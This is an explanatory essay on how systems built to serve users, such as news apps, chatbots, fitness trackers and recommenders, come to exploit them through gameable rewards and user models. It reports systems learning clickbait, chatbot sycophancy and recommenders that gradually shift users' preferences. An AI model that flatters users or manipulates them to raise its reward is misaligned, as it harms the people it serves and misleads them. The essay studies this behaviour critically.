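# How systems built to serve users come to exploit them, and the role of user modelling

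## What it means for a system to exploit its user

Much software learns from the people it serves. Video sites record what viewers finish, fitness trackers log when wearers move and sleep, and AI companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings. Most of this learning helps users, since a system that can predict what someone wants can offer it sooner. But the same learning can also harm them. A system *exploits* a user when it does better on its own objective by acting on a regularity in the user's behaviour, and this leaves the user worse off by their own standards. The exploitation is *unintended* when it results from what designers or operators trained or tuned the system to maximise, but none of them aimed at it.

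A news app has room for five stories on its opening screen. The developers want to show people stories worth reading, but they can't measure that, so they count taps and let the software adjust its choices to get more of them. Some weeks later, the screen is filling up with headlines that promise more than the articles deliver. Nobody at the company asked for these, but readers tap them more often. A reader who opened the app to find out whether her train line closes on Monday taps on a story about what commuters are about to lose, and three minutes later she still doesn't know.

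Each tap is a unit of *reward*, the quantity the system works to increase. The system's *policy* is the rule that determines its choice in each situation (this reader, this hour, these forty stories). *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn more reward. Taps are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers actually want, which is benefit to the reader. They are one measure of *engagement*, which is how much people click, watch, reply or return. They are also *gameable*, because harmful means can increase them as well as helpful ones. Thumbs-up ratings are a gameable proxy too, and in a chatbot trained on them the counterpart of the misleading headline is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

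The app also has a *user model*, a representation of the reader's goals, knowledge, traits or likely behaviour. It might be a profile that engineers designed by hand, a set of probabilities that each new tap updates (a Bayesian user model), or numbers inside a trained network that predict taps well. Software can adapt without a user model. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that turns to face whoever is speaking, which needs no lasting record of the person. Because misleading headlines work on readers in general, a crude model is enough to find them, but a more detailed model can identify which readers fall for which headlines.

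### The interaction loop

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe a pattern that covers the news app along with video games, online shops and fitness devices. They write about "intelligent software agents", by which they mean any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, acting on that model to reach its goals, and updating it with what comes back. In the cases that interest them the environment includes a person, and the interaction has three steps:

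1. The system picks an action from those open to it: which stories to show, in what order, at what time, with what picture.
2. The user responds. The response reveals something about the user's knowledge and preferences, and it also fixes how much reward the system's action earned.
3. The cycle repeats, and the system learns from each round.

The response in step 2, a tap, is both evidence about the reader and the system's reward, and much of the trouble starts with this overlap. A tap is poor evidence because it shows that a headline was attractive enough to tap but not why. Burr and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that Hensinger and colleagues ran in 2012. The experimenters collected the most-clicked stories from six news outlets, including the BBC, and paired each with a less popular story from the same section on the same day. They then fitted a function that scored how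 appealing a story looked to a given audience, using only its title and short description. On stories from 33 British and American outlets, the function predicted better than chance which of two stories people would click. It also ranked three tabloids, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun, above the BBC in appeal to the BBC's own audience.

Those readers could have gone to the tabloids but hadn't. Burr and colleagues suggest that such a system learns what people cannot resist, when it should be learning what they want. That seems a fair reading, but the experiment can't establish it, because beating chance is weak evidence and people choose a newspaper for reasons, such as trust, that a title and a summary don't convey. The result does show that the preferences people reveal by choosing an outlet can conflict with those they reveal by tapping headlines, and a system that has data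 only on the taps will follow those.

### Which part of the decision the system touches

To sort the ways a system can influence its user, Burr and colleagues model both parties as agents that try to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is to that agent. The expected utility of an action *a* in the current state *sᵢ* is

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) · U(a, sⱼ)

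Here *P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ)* is the agent's probability that the action leads to state *sⱼ*, and *U(a, sⱼ)* is what that result is worth to it. The agent calculates the expected utility of every action in the set *A* of available actions and takes the action with the highest. If an honest headline gets a tap 5% of the time and a misleading one 8% (the numbers are invented), and a tap is worth 1 to the app, then the expected utilities are 0.05 and 0.08, so the app chooses the misleading headline.

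The formula is an idealisation, since readers don't calculate before tapping, and many learning systems estimate the reward of an action directly without listing its outcomes. It is useful because it splits a decision into parts: the options *A*, the beliefs *P*, the values *U*, and the maximising itself, which people mostly replace with rules of thumb. Each kind of influence in the taxonomy acts on a different part of the user's decision.

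Coercion restricts the user's options. A reader who needs some information but can't skip the promotional video can no longer read without watching. Sites that require personal data for access do the same thing. However, it isn't always clear what counts as coercion. When German antitrust authorities examined Facebook's terms for data collection, one question was whether a network so popular that leaving it means isolation coerces its members or merely offers terms they are free to refuse.

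Deception distorts a user's beliefs about outcomes. Suppose an article is worth 5 to a reader if it answers her question and −1 if it doesn't, because it wastes her time. The headline leads her to believe there is an 80% chance of an answer, so tapping seems worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. Her reasoning is sound, but the true chance is 10%, so tapping is actually worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4.

In trading, the system influences the user through payoffs, by offering something that raises the user's utility as well as its own, such as a discount or a recommendation that really is the best deal. Recommender systems are meant to do this, and it is a considerable service when a catalogue has millions of items. But as Burr and colleagues point out, the system models the user's utility without adopting it as a goal. It benefits the user as a means to getting the click, and if it finds an easier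 way to get the click, nothing in its objective favours the honest trade.

Nudging influences users through their biases, without changing the options, prices or facts. Examples include a pre-ticked box, the order of a list, and a reminder timed for when people are paying attention. A nudge may or may not leave the user better off. User models make nudges more effective. In studies with 3.5 million people, Matz and colleagues (2017) found that messages matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These figures don't show whether people were glad they clicked or bought.

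So exploitation isn't the same as any one of these. A real trade is never exploitation, because the user gains. Clickbait nearly always is, while some nudges are and others aren't.

All four kinds assume that the user stays the same from one round to the next. In practice, both the user and the system learn, which is called *co-adaptation*, and Burr and colleagues add "second-order effects" for cases where long use changes the user's own *P* or *U*. Beliefs change when a reader takes a feed selected for taps as a fair sample of what people think. Values change when using the system alters what the user wants, which is called a *preference shift*. Burr and colleagues include here habits that may grow into addiction, and they mention pulling down a screen to refresh it, which only sometimes brings up a new notification, much like a slot machine. Positive feedback drives these effects. A video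 that leaves the viewer wanting another strengthens the need that led them to watch, whereas a search engine that answers a question ends the need for that answer.

Burr and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for either effect was limited in 2018. The reviews they cite found too little evidence to call heavy social-media use an addiction. They also cite Boxell and colleagues, who found that political polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to be online.

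A system can have a second-order effect without planning ahead. A *myopic* system, which maximises only the immediate reward, can change its users as a by-product. A *far-sighted* system also counts later rewards, so changing the user can increase the total reward it is maximising. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that no recommender can addict someone in a single step. However, one that optimises over many steps could gradually addict a user.

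### Four notions of manipulation

Most people would call such cases manipulation, which is much harder to define than exploitation. Roughly, it means influence that works around a person's judgement, usually without their noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of the proposed definitions into three families (manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure) and finds counterexamples to the first. Carroll and colleagues instead ask which notions any definition would have to draw on to apply to AI systems, and they arrive at incentives, intent, covertness and harm, none of which is easy to define.

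A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. The news app has an incentive to mislead if misleading headlines get more taps. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system with too little data or training may never learn to manipulate. Nor is it strictly necessary, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. But Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, and designers can change those incentives.

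Intent distinguishes systematic exploitation from exploitation that happens by chance. Carroll and colleagues use a definition in which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition does not attribute a mind to the system or relieve its designers of responsibility.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly count as manipulation even though they are hard to miss. The requirement also seems too easy for software to meet. Hardly anyone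 understands how a recommender picks its items, so almost everything it does would count as covert.

By one definition, from Richens and colleagues, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. This requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison is contentious. Comparing users with how they were before counts every change as damage, including what they learned from the news. Comparing them with how they would have developed without the recommender is better, but "without" could mean a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. Some influences also look both manipulative and beneficial. For example, changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations because people don't bother to change it back.

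The definition of exploitation draws on two of these notions. The system must gain, which is close to the idea of an incentive, and the user must be harmed, as judged by the user's own standards. Neither covertness nor intent is required, so exploitation and manipulation overlap without either containing the other. Someone can be quite aware of an endless video feed, regret every evening spent on it, and still be exploited by it.

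### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Many philosophers define manipulation as intentional. Noggle's influential trickery account, for example, defines it by the intention to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion. On such a view, the news app can't manipulate anybody, and calling an algorithm manipulative is a loose way of describing the people behind it. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog, raises the possibility that the real manipulators are the designers and companies who build the algorithms to have certain effects on us.

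Requiring intent works well where somebody wanted the effect, but badly for the news app, whose developers wanted taps and did not intend to confuse commuters. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes the general point that an account that requires an intention to trick cannot cover manipulation that emerges unintentionally from a system's automated behaviour. A defender of the intent requirement can accept this and say that the developers were careless, which is a different fault, but the reader's position is the same either way.

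The definition of manipulation by language agents that Kenton and colleagues give in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) does not require intent, partly because they want to notice the behaviour when it occurs so that someone can mitigate it. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that even a human manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. Without that requirement, they acknowledge, the definition may include behaviour that few would call manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a story that plays on the emotions.

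Carroll and colleagues see a further problem with leaving intent out. A system that learns by trial and error will sometimes do something once, as an experiment, and never repeat it. Even if the act was covert, harmful and incentivised, it looks more like an accident than manipulation.

One way to meet that worry is to keep intent but define it by behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) does this to distinguish incidental from systematic manipulation. The test it cites has four conditions: the system had other actions available, it can recognise when the outcome occurs, it predicts that the action will bring the outcome about, and the outcome benefits it. The news app had other headlines to show, it registers taps, it predicts that the misleading headline will get one, and the tap earns reward, so by this test it intends the tap. But it cannot register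 whether the reader came away with a false impression, so it doesn't intend to mislead her. Clickbait of this sort would then be systematic but not intentionally deceptive. Carroll and colleagues also raise the practical difficulty that checking what a system predicts may require access to a world model that is only implicit in its workings.

Others look for the intent, or a substitute for it, outside the software. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), one can impute intention to an AI from its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, its user's intentions, or its foreseeable effects. When nobody intended the manipulation, the imputation rests mostly on foreseeable effects, which comes close to replacing intent with negligence. *Rethinking Manipulation*, also on the Cardiff blog, replaces intent with function. On its account, microtargeting and similar online influences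 are not accidental, even when nobody intends them, because their function is to affect people.

Baron's account of human manipulators probably fits the app best. It requires only that the manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. The app's objective is to get taps, and nothing in that objective discourages misleading people to get them. Whether this counts as manipulation matters most when someone has to assign blame. Laws differ on whether intent is required; according to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. People can find and fix the harm without settling whether it is manipulation, and the definition of exploitation leaves that question open.

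### Designed, unintended and borrowed

In some cases the intent is clear. Deceptive design, also known by the older name "dark patterns", covers interfaces that people design by hand to take advantage of users' biases. Carroll and colleagues mention bait-and-switch advertising and the "roach motel" subscription, which is quick to start but much harder to cancel. The remedy is direct because a person decided to design the interface that way, and that decision can be reversed.

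When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails, this is misuse by a third party rather than a system exploiting its user. The emails serve the fraudster's objective, not the system's, and the victim may never have used the system. Such misuse can do great damage, but it would continue even if every system served its own users perfectly, and a system that did so might even make the fraud more effective.

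Many cases of exploitation are neither fully designed nor purely accidental. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists several possible sources of AI manipulation: developers' intent, a misspecified objective, personalisation that builds trust in the system, and design meant to keep the user engaged. The last is hard to classify because a company that tells its software to maximise time on the site has chosen the goal but left the tactics to the optimiser. Sometimes the company also has a fair idea of what those tactics will be. A former president of Facebook said of the feedback loops in such products that "you're exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

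The optimiser doesn't have to be a learning algorithm. If a team spends months testing pairs of page versions on live users and keeping whichever gets more clicks, it can end up with a manipulative page that no one on the team would have proposed.

Exploitation can also become intentional without any change in the software. Recommender companies have had to explicitly demote clickbait and angry posts, so they knew that these were rising in the rankings. Once the news app's developers have read the complaints and looked at the headlines, they are acting deliberately if they leave the reward unchanged.

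### A tracker that nags

A fitness tracker is a good test case because it does many of the same things as the news app but does not seem to exploit its wearer. Burr and colleagues describe one that monitors its wearer's activity and picks a personalised time in the evening to remind her of the 11:15 bedtime she had committed to. Suppose its reward is the number of nights she keeps to that bedtime, and it sends three reminders because it has learned that she ignores a single reminder but gives in to the third. She swears at it, goes to bed, and is glad the next morning.

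The tracker does better on its own objective by acting on a regularity in her behaviour, so whether it exploits her depends on whether she is worse off by her own standards. She is worse off by her standards at 11 p.m., but not by her standards the next morning. The morning standards take priority because she committed herself to them beforehand and endorses the result afterwards, so this isn't exploitation. It may still be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes "continually nagging" in its list of tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative, even though nagging isn't covert.

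If the reward alone changes, so that it counts how often she opens the app, the user model stays the same and, at first, so do the reminders. But the tracker will learn that a message at 11:30 about her sleep score gets her to pick up the phone, and she will lie awake reading charts. The same knowledge of her weakness now works against the goal she bought the device for.

The verdict on the original tracker depends heavily on her being glad later, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Carroll and colleagues consider asking users whether they approve of a change after it has occurred, and they note a debate over whether a person's earlier and later selves can be compared at all. A device that trained its wearer to take pride in an unbroken streak would also get her approval, even if keeping up the streak was damaging her knees. Her earlier commitment matters because it is a standard the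 device did not help create. If she had never made one, and the tracker had turned her into someone who is pleased to be in bed by 11:15, the tracker would have partly produced her approval. The definition gives no clear answer in that case because it doesn't specify which of her standards counts.

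## How a user model is built and what it is for

A sleep tracker can use the same user model to get its wearer to bed or to keep her awake reading charts. By the 1970s, researchers were building user models to help people. Users differ in what they know and want, so a program that treats them all alike will serve many of them badly. But few people will answer a long questionnaire before they get any help. A user model lets the program adjust to each person using a few facts and a good deal of guesswork.

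In *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979), the computer scientist Elaine Rich compares user modelling to a librarian's work. Someone asks for books on China. He might be a child who has seen a television programme, a student with a term paper to write, a tourist, or a scholar of Eastern thought. The librarian can see roughly how old he is, assumes he doesn't read Chinese until he shows otherwise, and asks about the rest. Rich thought a program needed to model its users only if they varied and it could respond to them in different ways.

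By 1983, many programs contained a model of one typical user. Game-playing programs, for example, assumed that the opponent would always make the best possible move, although real opponents have quirks that a human player would look out for. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, argued that people often vary too much for one model to fit them all. A program can build a model of an individual from what users say about themselves or from what it infers from their behaviour, and the model can include anything from the current topic to a lasting taste. Rich chose to infer lasting traits, partly because people find it annoying to describe themselves and aren't very good at it. The drawback is that users may not know what is in a model they didn't write.

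### Stereotypes

Rich's program, Grundy, recommended novels using stereotypes, which are clusters of characteristics that tend to occur together. Each characteristic has a value, usually between −5 and 5, and a confidence rating between 0 and 1,000. In the sports person stereotype, for example, liking for thrills has a value of 5 and a confidence rating of 700, while liking for romance has a value of −5 and a rating of 500. Events that Rich calls triggers activate a stereotype. A trigger can be the user's first name, a word he chooses to describe himself, or an answer about television. Every new user also gets an "any person" stereotype with middling values and very low confidence ratings, which keeps the program from suggesting anything offensive until it has better information.

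In Rich's sample session, a man types the name John Greene, and "John" activates the stereotype for men, which predicts a tolerance for violence, a taste for fast plots and no interest in romance. He describes himself with words that include "humorous", "Jewish" and "eccentric". The program, Grundy, infers from "Jewish" that he is politically liberal, so it offers him a novel about a girl who trains as a nun and leaves just before her final vows. He says it doesn't sound good. Grundy then asks about each of its reasons for the choice, starting with those most likely to be wrong. He says the problem isn't the depth of the characters, the amount of romance or the politics, and then says that he isn't interested in the relationship of man to God. Grundy corrects that entry and moves on to books for eccentrics, and he accepts *The Crying of Lot 49*.

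When stereotypes give conflicting values, Grundy averages them, weighting each by its rating, and lowers its confidence. One woman told it that she was a feminist and an intellectual. The feminist stereotype put her piety at −5 with a rating of 800, but the stereotypes for women and intellectuals gave different values, so her final value was −3 with a rating of 423. The profile records which stereotypes led to each entry, so the program can trace a bad recommendation to its source. Grundy also uses the profile to decide which of a book's features to mention.

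*Building and Exploiting User Models* (Rich, 1979) reports experiments in which stereotypes contributed significantly to useful user models despite being inherently imperfect. One imperfection was that early guesses counted for more than later ones, because they determined which questions came next. Rich also cites evidence that human stereotypes survive because people ignore whatever contradicts them, but left open how far a computer's stereotypes would share this fault. Rich's system, Grundy, had some protection because it asked users what had gone wrong.

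### Inferring needs from evidence

Grundy's ratings behaved somewhat like probabilities, but Rich set them by hand and combined them with rules of her own. A Bayesian user model uses probability theory itself. The best-known early example is Lumière, a Microsoft project that began in 1993 and tried to infer what help Excel users needed as they worked. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper that dates from the late 1990s, describes how they built it.

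The researchers first tested whether people could work out what a user was trying to do by watching the user's screen. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks while Excel experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor. The volunteers believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often infer a volunteer's goal, but they were usually unsure, and their wrong guesses misled the volunteers, who took even irrelevant advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. When the experts saw this, they concluded that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and phrased their suggestions conditionally ("if you are trying to do x").

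The studies also showed which clues the experts relied on. People who needed help searched through several menus, paused suddenly after a burst of activity, undid what they had just done, or closed a dialogue box soon after opening it. Horvitz and colleagues put these clues into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows with probabilities attached show how variables influence each other. For example, needing help makes a pause more likely, but so does a distraction, and a hard task makes someone more likely to need help. Older clues counted for less, and for some the experts set a half-life, measured in actions the user had taken since. The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions.

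### From a probability to an offer of help

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a model of this kind leads to a decision. Before looking at what the user is doing, the system puts the probability that she needs help at 0.2 (the *prior*). She then makes a long pause. People who need help pause like this with probability 0.6, and people who don't with probability 0.15. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability, or *posterior*:

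P(needs help | pause) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

Whether the system should now offer help depends on what each outcome is worth to her. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, distinguishes four outcomes, since the system can act or not and the user may or may not have the goal in question. Suppose they are worth the following:

| | She needs help | She doesn't need help |
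|---|---|---|
| System offers help | +10 | −8 |
| System stays silent | −4 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that she needs help, the two choices have these expected utilities:

EU(offer) = 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

EU(silence) = −4p

Offering help and staying silent have equal value when 22*p* = 8, so the system should offer help whenever *p* is above about 0.36. Before the pause, *p* was 0.2, an offer was worth −4.4 and silence −0.8, so the system was right to stay silent. After the pause, *p* is 0.5, an offer is worth 1 and silence −2, so the system should offer help.

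Horvitz notes that the threshold falls when a user is in a hurry, because failing to help her then does more harm. Better design can lower it too. If the offer appears in a small window that goes away by itself, the harm from an unwanted offer might be 2 instead of 8, and the system could then offer help whenever the probability that she wants it is above 0.125.

Suppose the developers leave the user model alone but give the system a reward of 1 for each offer the user accepts and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for an offer is then the probability that she accepts it, and the reward for silence is 0. Even if she would accept only one offer in ten, the expected reward of 0.1 is higher than the reward for silence, so the system always offers. It still calculates 0.2 before the pause and 0.5 after it, but these numbers no longer affect what it does. On her own scale, each offer before the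 pause leaves her 3.6 worse off than silence would.

The developers also cannot assume that an accepted offer was useful. The volunteers in Microsoft's study accepted bad advice and spent time on it. If the system updated its model as though every acceptance meant the user had needed help, it would repeat the experts' mistake, and nothing would prompt it to become more cautious.

### The assistant that shipped

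Lumière offered help when the probability that the user needed it exceeded a threshold she could set. The suggestion appeared in a small window with a slider between "bother me less" and "bother me more", which Horvitz calls a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, his web page about the work. If she ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and disappeared.

The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in January 1997, best known for its paperclip character, used parts of this research. Its models were broader but shallower, covering up to thousands of goals in each Office application. It kept no lasting profile of the user, did not estimate her skill, and considered only a few recent actions. It also left out the component that decided when to interrupt. Users got the results of the Bayesian inference only if they asked for help. The unrequested tips came from a fairly simple set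 of rules that the Office team had added. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan because they expected the tips to be distracting.

So the interruptions came from rules that didn't use the estimate of need. But this account comes from a researcher whose design the company had passed over, and he reports no test of whether Lumière's interruptions would have annoyed people less. Either way, the tips were often badly timed but weren't exploitation, because the company earned nothing by showing them.

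In his 1999 paper, Horvitz applied the same reasoning to Lookout, a program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. A classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated how likely the user was to want this help. Lookout could wait, act, or ask her, and it asked when her wishes were less clear. If it couldn't find an exact time in the message, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to her. Horvitz recommends that systems in general do less when they are uncertain, but do it correctly.

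### Students and shoppers

A tutoring program has to track a student's knowledge while trying to change it. *Knowledge tracing* does this by storing, for each skill, the probability that the student has mastered it, and updating it after each answer. The standard version uses four numbers: the chance that she knew the skill at the start, the chance that she learns it on any one attempt, the chance of a slip (a wrong answer although she knows the skill), and the chance that she guesses correctly without knowing it.

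Suppose a tutor estimates a 0.4 probability that a girl can add fractions, with a 0.1 chance of a slip, a 0.2 chance of a lucky guess and a 0.15 chance of learning from each attempt (these numbers are invented too). If she answers correctly, the estimate rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, then to 0.79 after allowing for learning. If she answers wrongly, it falls to 0.08, and the same allowance raises it to about 0.22. The tutor keeps setting fraction problems until the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.95.

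The figures for slips and guesses are assumptions about how students make mistakes. These assumptions fail if a student gets her right answers by clicking through the hints, because the estimate of her knowledge then rises while she learns nothing.

A shop with millions of products can't rely on hand-written stereotypes or a separate probability for every taste. *Collaborative filtering* needs no descriptions. It models a customer as the list of things she has bought, watched or rated, finds people whose lists overlap with hers, and recommends other items from their lists. The system shows head torches to a customer with a tent and a stove because other people with tents and stoves bought them, although nothing in the system represents camping. Many later recommenders compress each user's list into a row of numbers, and language models also have unlabelled representations of the people they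 are talking to.

Müller (2004), in *Can user models be learned at all?*, describes how much can go wrong between a user's interest and the system's record of it. The user has an interest and chooses an action that she thinks will serve it, given her understanding of the system. The system registers an event, and a built-in rule interprets that event as a sign of interest. An error at any of these stages ends up in the model. For example, someone who buys a bestseller for a relative's birthday makes the model of his own tastes less accurate, and a reader who leaves a page open during a coffee break appears to be very interested in it.

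Müller concludes that machine learning in this field often imitates users' behaviour without modelling the users, and that Amazon will therefore never learn what an individual is interested in. The claim about Amazon seems too strong, because a shop can ask whether a purchase is a gift. But he is right that predicting behaviour is different from understanding it. A shop that only wants to sell has little reason to distinguish the two, since someone who bought a birthday present this year may well buy another next year.

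### Planning a change before making it

The designs described so far choose what to offer. An *adaptive interface* instead changes its own layout, which causes a problem that a recommendation doesn't, because people remember where things are. A menu that moves the most-used commands to the top saves some scrolling but makes everything else harder to find.

*Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Bailly and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that tries to weigh this drawback before making any change. Its user model simulates three ways of looking for an item in a menu: reading from the top down, skipping to the group where the item should be, or going straight to the remembered position. If the item isn't where the simulated user expects it, the model adds a penalty for surprise and slows the search. The system estimates from the real user's clicks which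 items she wants and which positions she has learned.

The system then works as follows:

1. It lists the possible changes, such as moving an item, swapping two groups or leaving the menu alone. A 15-item menu allows over 500 of them.
2. It simulates sequences of changes several steps ahead and uses the three search models to predict how much time each sequence would save or cost. It spends most of its effort on the sequences that look promising.
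3. It makes the first change of the best sequence, watches another session of use, and plans again.

The designers can set the system to average the three predictions, use the most favourable one, or use the worst. Under the last setting, called *conservative*, a change has to be acceptable however the user searches. Planning several steps ahead keeps the system from making a change that helps a beginner but gets in her way a month later.

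Todi and colleagues tested the method on 18 people with 15-item menus. Selecting an item took 2.16 seconds on average with the planned menus, 2.28 with menus that never changed and 2.30 with menus sorted by frequency of use. Sorting by frequency, the obvious way to adapt a menu, gave no measurable benefit over leaving it fixed. For items below the top three positions, it was clearly slower than planning, at 2.80 seconds against 2.45. Planned menus were only about 5% faster than fixed ones, and all the menus started in random order, which left more room for improvement than a designer's menu would have. The test lasted a single session, so it can't show how people would feel after months of small changes.

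The planner served its users because its reward was the time they saved. Todi and colleagues say their formulation doesn't settle what the right objective is, and they list increasing engagement among the goals a designer might choose.

Todi and colleagues wrote their models of menu search by hand. In *MARLUI* (Langerak, Christen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated user instead learned to operate the interface while the interface learned to adapt to it. The task was to dress a character in virtual reality, using a toolbar with room for three items. The simulated user had a goal, such as a red shirt and a blue backpack, and the interface chose which items to show without access to that goal. Both received the same reward, which was higher the closer the character came to the goal and the less time this took.

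Training an adaptive interface together with a simulated user addresses a problem with logged data. People change their behaviour when an interface starts adapting to them, so records of how they used a fixed interface may not predict how they will use an adaptive one. When 12 real people tried the trained toolbar, they needed 4.2 actions per task, compared with 6.2 on a fixed toolbar. This was about as good as two classifiers the researchers had trained on over 3,000 logged interactions. But people weren't significantly faster, taking 12.8 seconds with the adaptive toolbar and 12.6 with the fixed one. Langerak and colleagues suggest people had learned where things were on the fixed toolbar. Their simulated user took time to search, decide and move, but it didn't become familiar with a layout, so training didn't reward the interface for keeping its layout stable.

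### Inferring goals from behaviour

An interface that doesn't know the user's goal has to work it out from her actions. A common way is to assume that people usually do what serves their goals and sometimes make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. This is the *noisily rational* model of choice:

P(a | g) = exp(β · V(a, g)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · V(a′, g))

Here *V(a, g)* is how well action *a* serves goal *g*, and the sum runs over all the actions *a′* available to the person. The number *β* measures how reliably she chooses actions that serve her goal. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and when *β* is large she almost always takes the best action. After seeing an action, a system can use Bayes' rule with this formula to update the probability of each goal.

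The method works well if people err in the way the formula assumes, but habits don't fit it. For example, a woman's messages icon may have been in the bottom right corner of her phone for years when an update puts a video app there. She still taps the corner out of habit, and the phone's software has to infer which app she wants. If the right app is worth 1 to her, the wrong one 0, and β is 2, then by the formula she would tap the app she wants 88% of the time. The software starts with a probability of 10% that she wants videos. After one tap this rises to 45%, after two to 86% and after three to 98%.

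She wanted her messages every time. The formula treats errors as independent, which makes three identical errors in a row very unlikely, so the software assigns a high probability to her having wanted what she tapped. More taps of this kind raise that probability further. If the formula had allowed for habit, with, say, an 80% chance on each occasion that she taps the corner whatever she wants, the same three taps would have raised the probability from 10% to only 16%.

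The software may fill her screen with videos even while trying to give her what she wants. She will then tap videos more often, which seems to confirm the inference. The harm here doesn't come from a bad reward. The formula can also go wrong when she misjudges what an action will do. For example, her tap on a misleading headline looks like a wish to read the article it actually leads to.

A preference or a habit could explain her taps, so the software needs other evidence to tell which she has. Closing the video app within a second suggests a mistake, and Lumière treated the quick closing of a dialogue box in the same way. The software could also move the video icon and see whether her thumb follows it. Or it could ask her, although Rich cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson which suggest that people are bad at reporting their own mental processes.

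### Sharing the user's goal

When to ask and when to act is a central question in *assistance games*. An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. The person knows the goal, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible goal and learns more by watching what she does. Langerak and colleagues' toolbar and simulated user have this structure.

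The machine can gain by asking questions and accepting correction because its reward depends on a goal it is unsure of. Suppose the phone's software can reserve the corner for one of the two apps. The right choice gives both players a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. Asking a question always gets a true answer but reduces the reward by 0.1 because it bothers the user. If the software assigns equal probability to each app being the right choice, choosing at once has an expected reward of 0 and asking has one of 0.9, so it asks. It has reason to count taps and accepted offers only as evidence of what she wants.

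But a shared goal doesn't protect her if the software misunderstands how she makes mistakes. After three taps, the software that ignores habit estimates a 98% chance that she wants videos, so choosing them seems to be worth 0.96. That is more than 0.9, so it goes ahead without asking. The software that allows for habit estimates an 84% chance that she wants messages, which makes choosing them worth about 0.69, so it asks and finds out. The software is cautious only while it is uncertain, and a bad model of the person can remove that uncertainty after a few observations.

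It is also hard to give a real product the reward that the theory assumes. Developers cannot enter a user's goal into the software as a number, so they use a proxy. The company also has its own goals. In the basic version of the game, the person's goal stays fixed, so it does not cover a wearer whose tracker has gradually changed what she is pleased about in the morning.

### Side effects of adaptation

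Even a system with a good reward and a fairly accurate user model can be unpleasant to use. Jameson (2009), in *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing*, compares such problems to the side effects of a medicine, which may be unrelated to its purpose. For each kind of side effect, he looks at its causes, how it changes with long use, and how designers might prevent it.

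Loss of control is one problem with systems that adapt to their users. In an ordinary spreadsheet, the user can choose how numbers look and when formulas recalculate. Offering a choice between two styles of spoken dialogue may be much harder when developers have taken years to get even one working well. People sometimes get used to a style they dislike, but encountering it repeatedly can also make them more frustrated. Jameson suggests letting users react with something as simple as "I don't like what just happened". He also describes a system called MICA that recommends changes to an interface and lets the user accept all, some or none of them.

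Adaptive systems are also hard to predict. In Todi and colleagues' study, 15 of the 18 participants noticed that the menus sorted by frequency were changing, but only two noticed how. One participant described skipping down the menu and then having to go back to the top. Users can also miss a system's improvements. Jameson imagines someone who dictates an email full of technical terms early on, gets nonsense and never tries again, so she doesn't find out that the system has since learned her vocabulary. Designers can keep the basic layout fixed and make the system adapt slowly at first, but users may then take longer to see any benefit.

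Most side effects fade as people gain experience with a system, but the range of things they encounter tends to keep narrowing. A recommender may broaden someone's tastes in the first weeks and then offer more and more of what they already like. People also lose skills when they leave tasks to software. Jameson doesn't think all narrowing is harmful (few people miss what their spam filter removes), and he thinks users should decide how much of it they want. Recommenders can give some weight to variety, and a shop can keep its full catalogue easy to reach.

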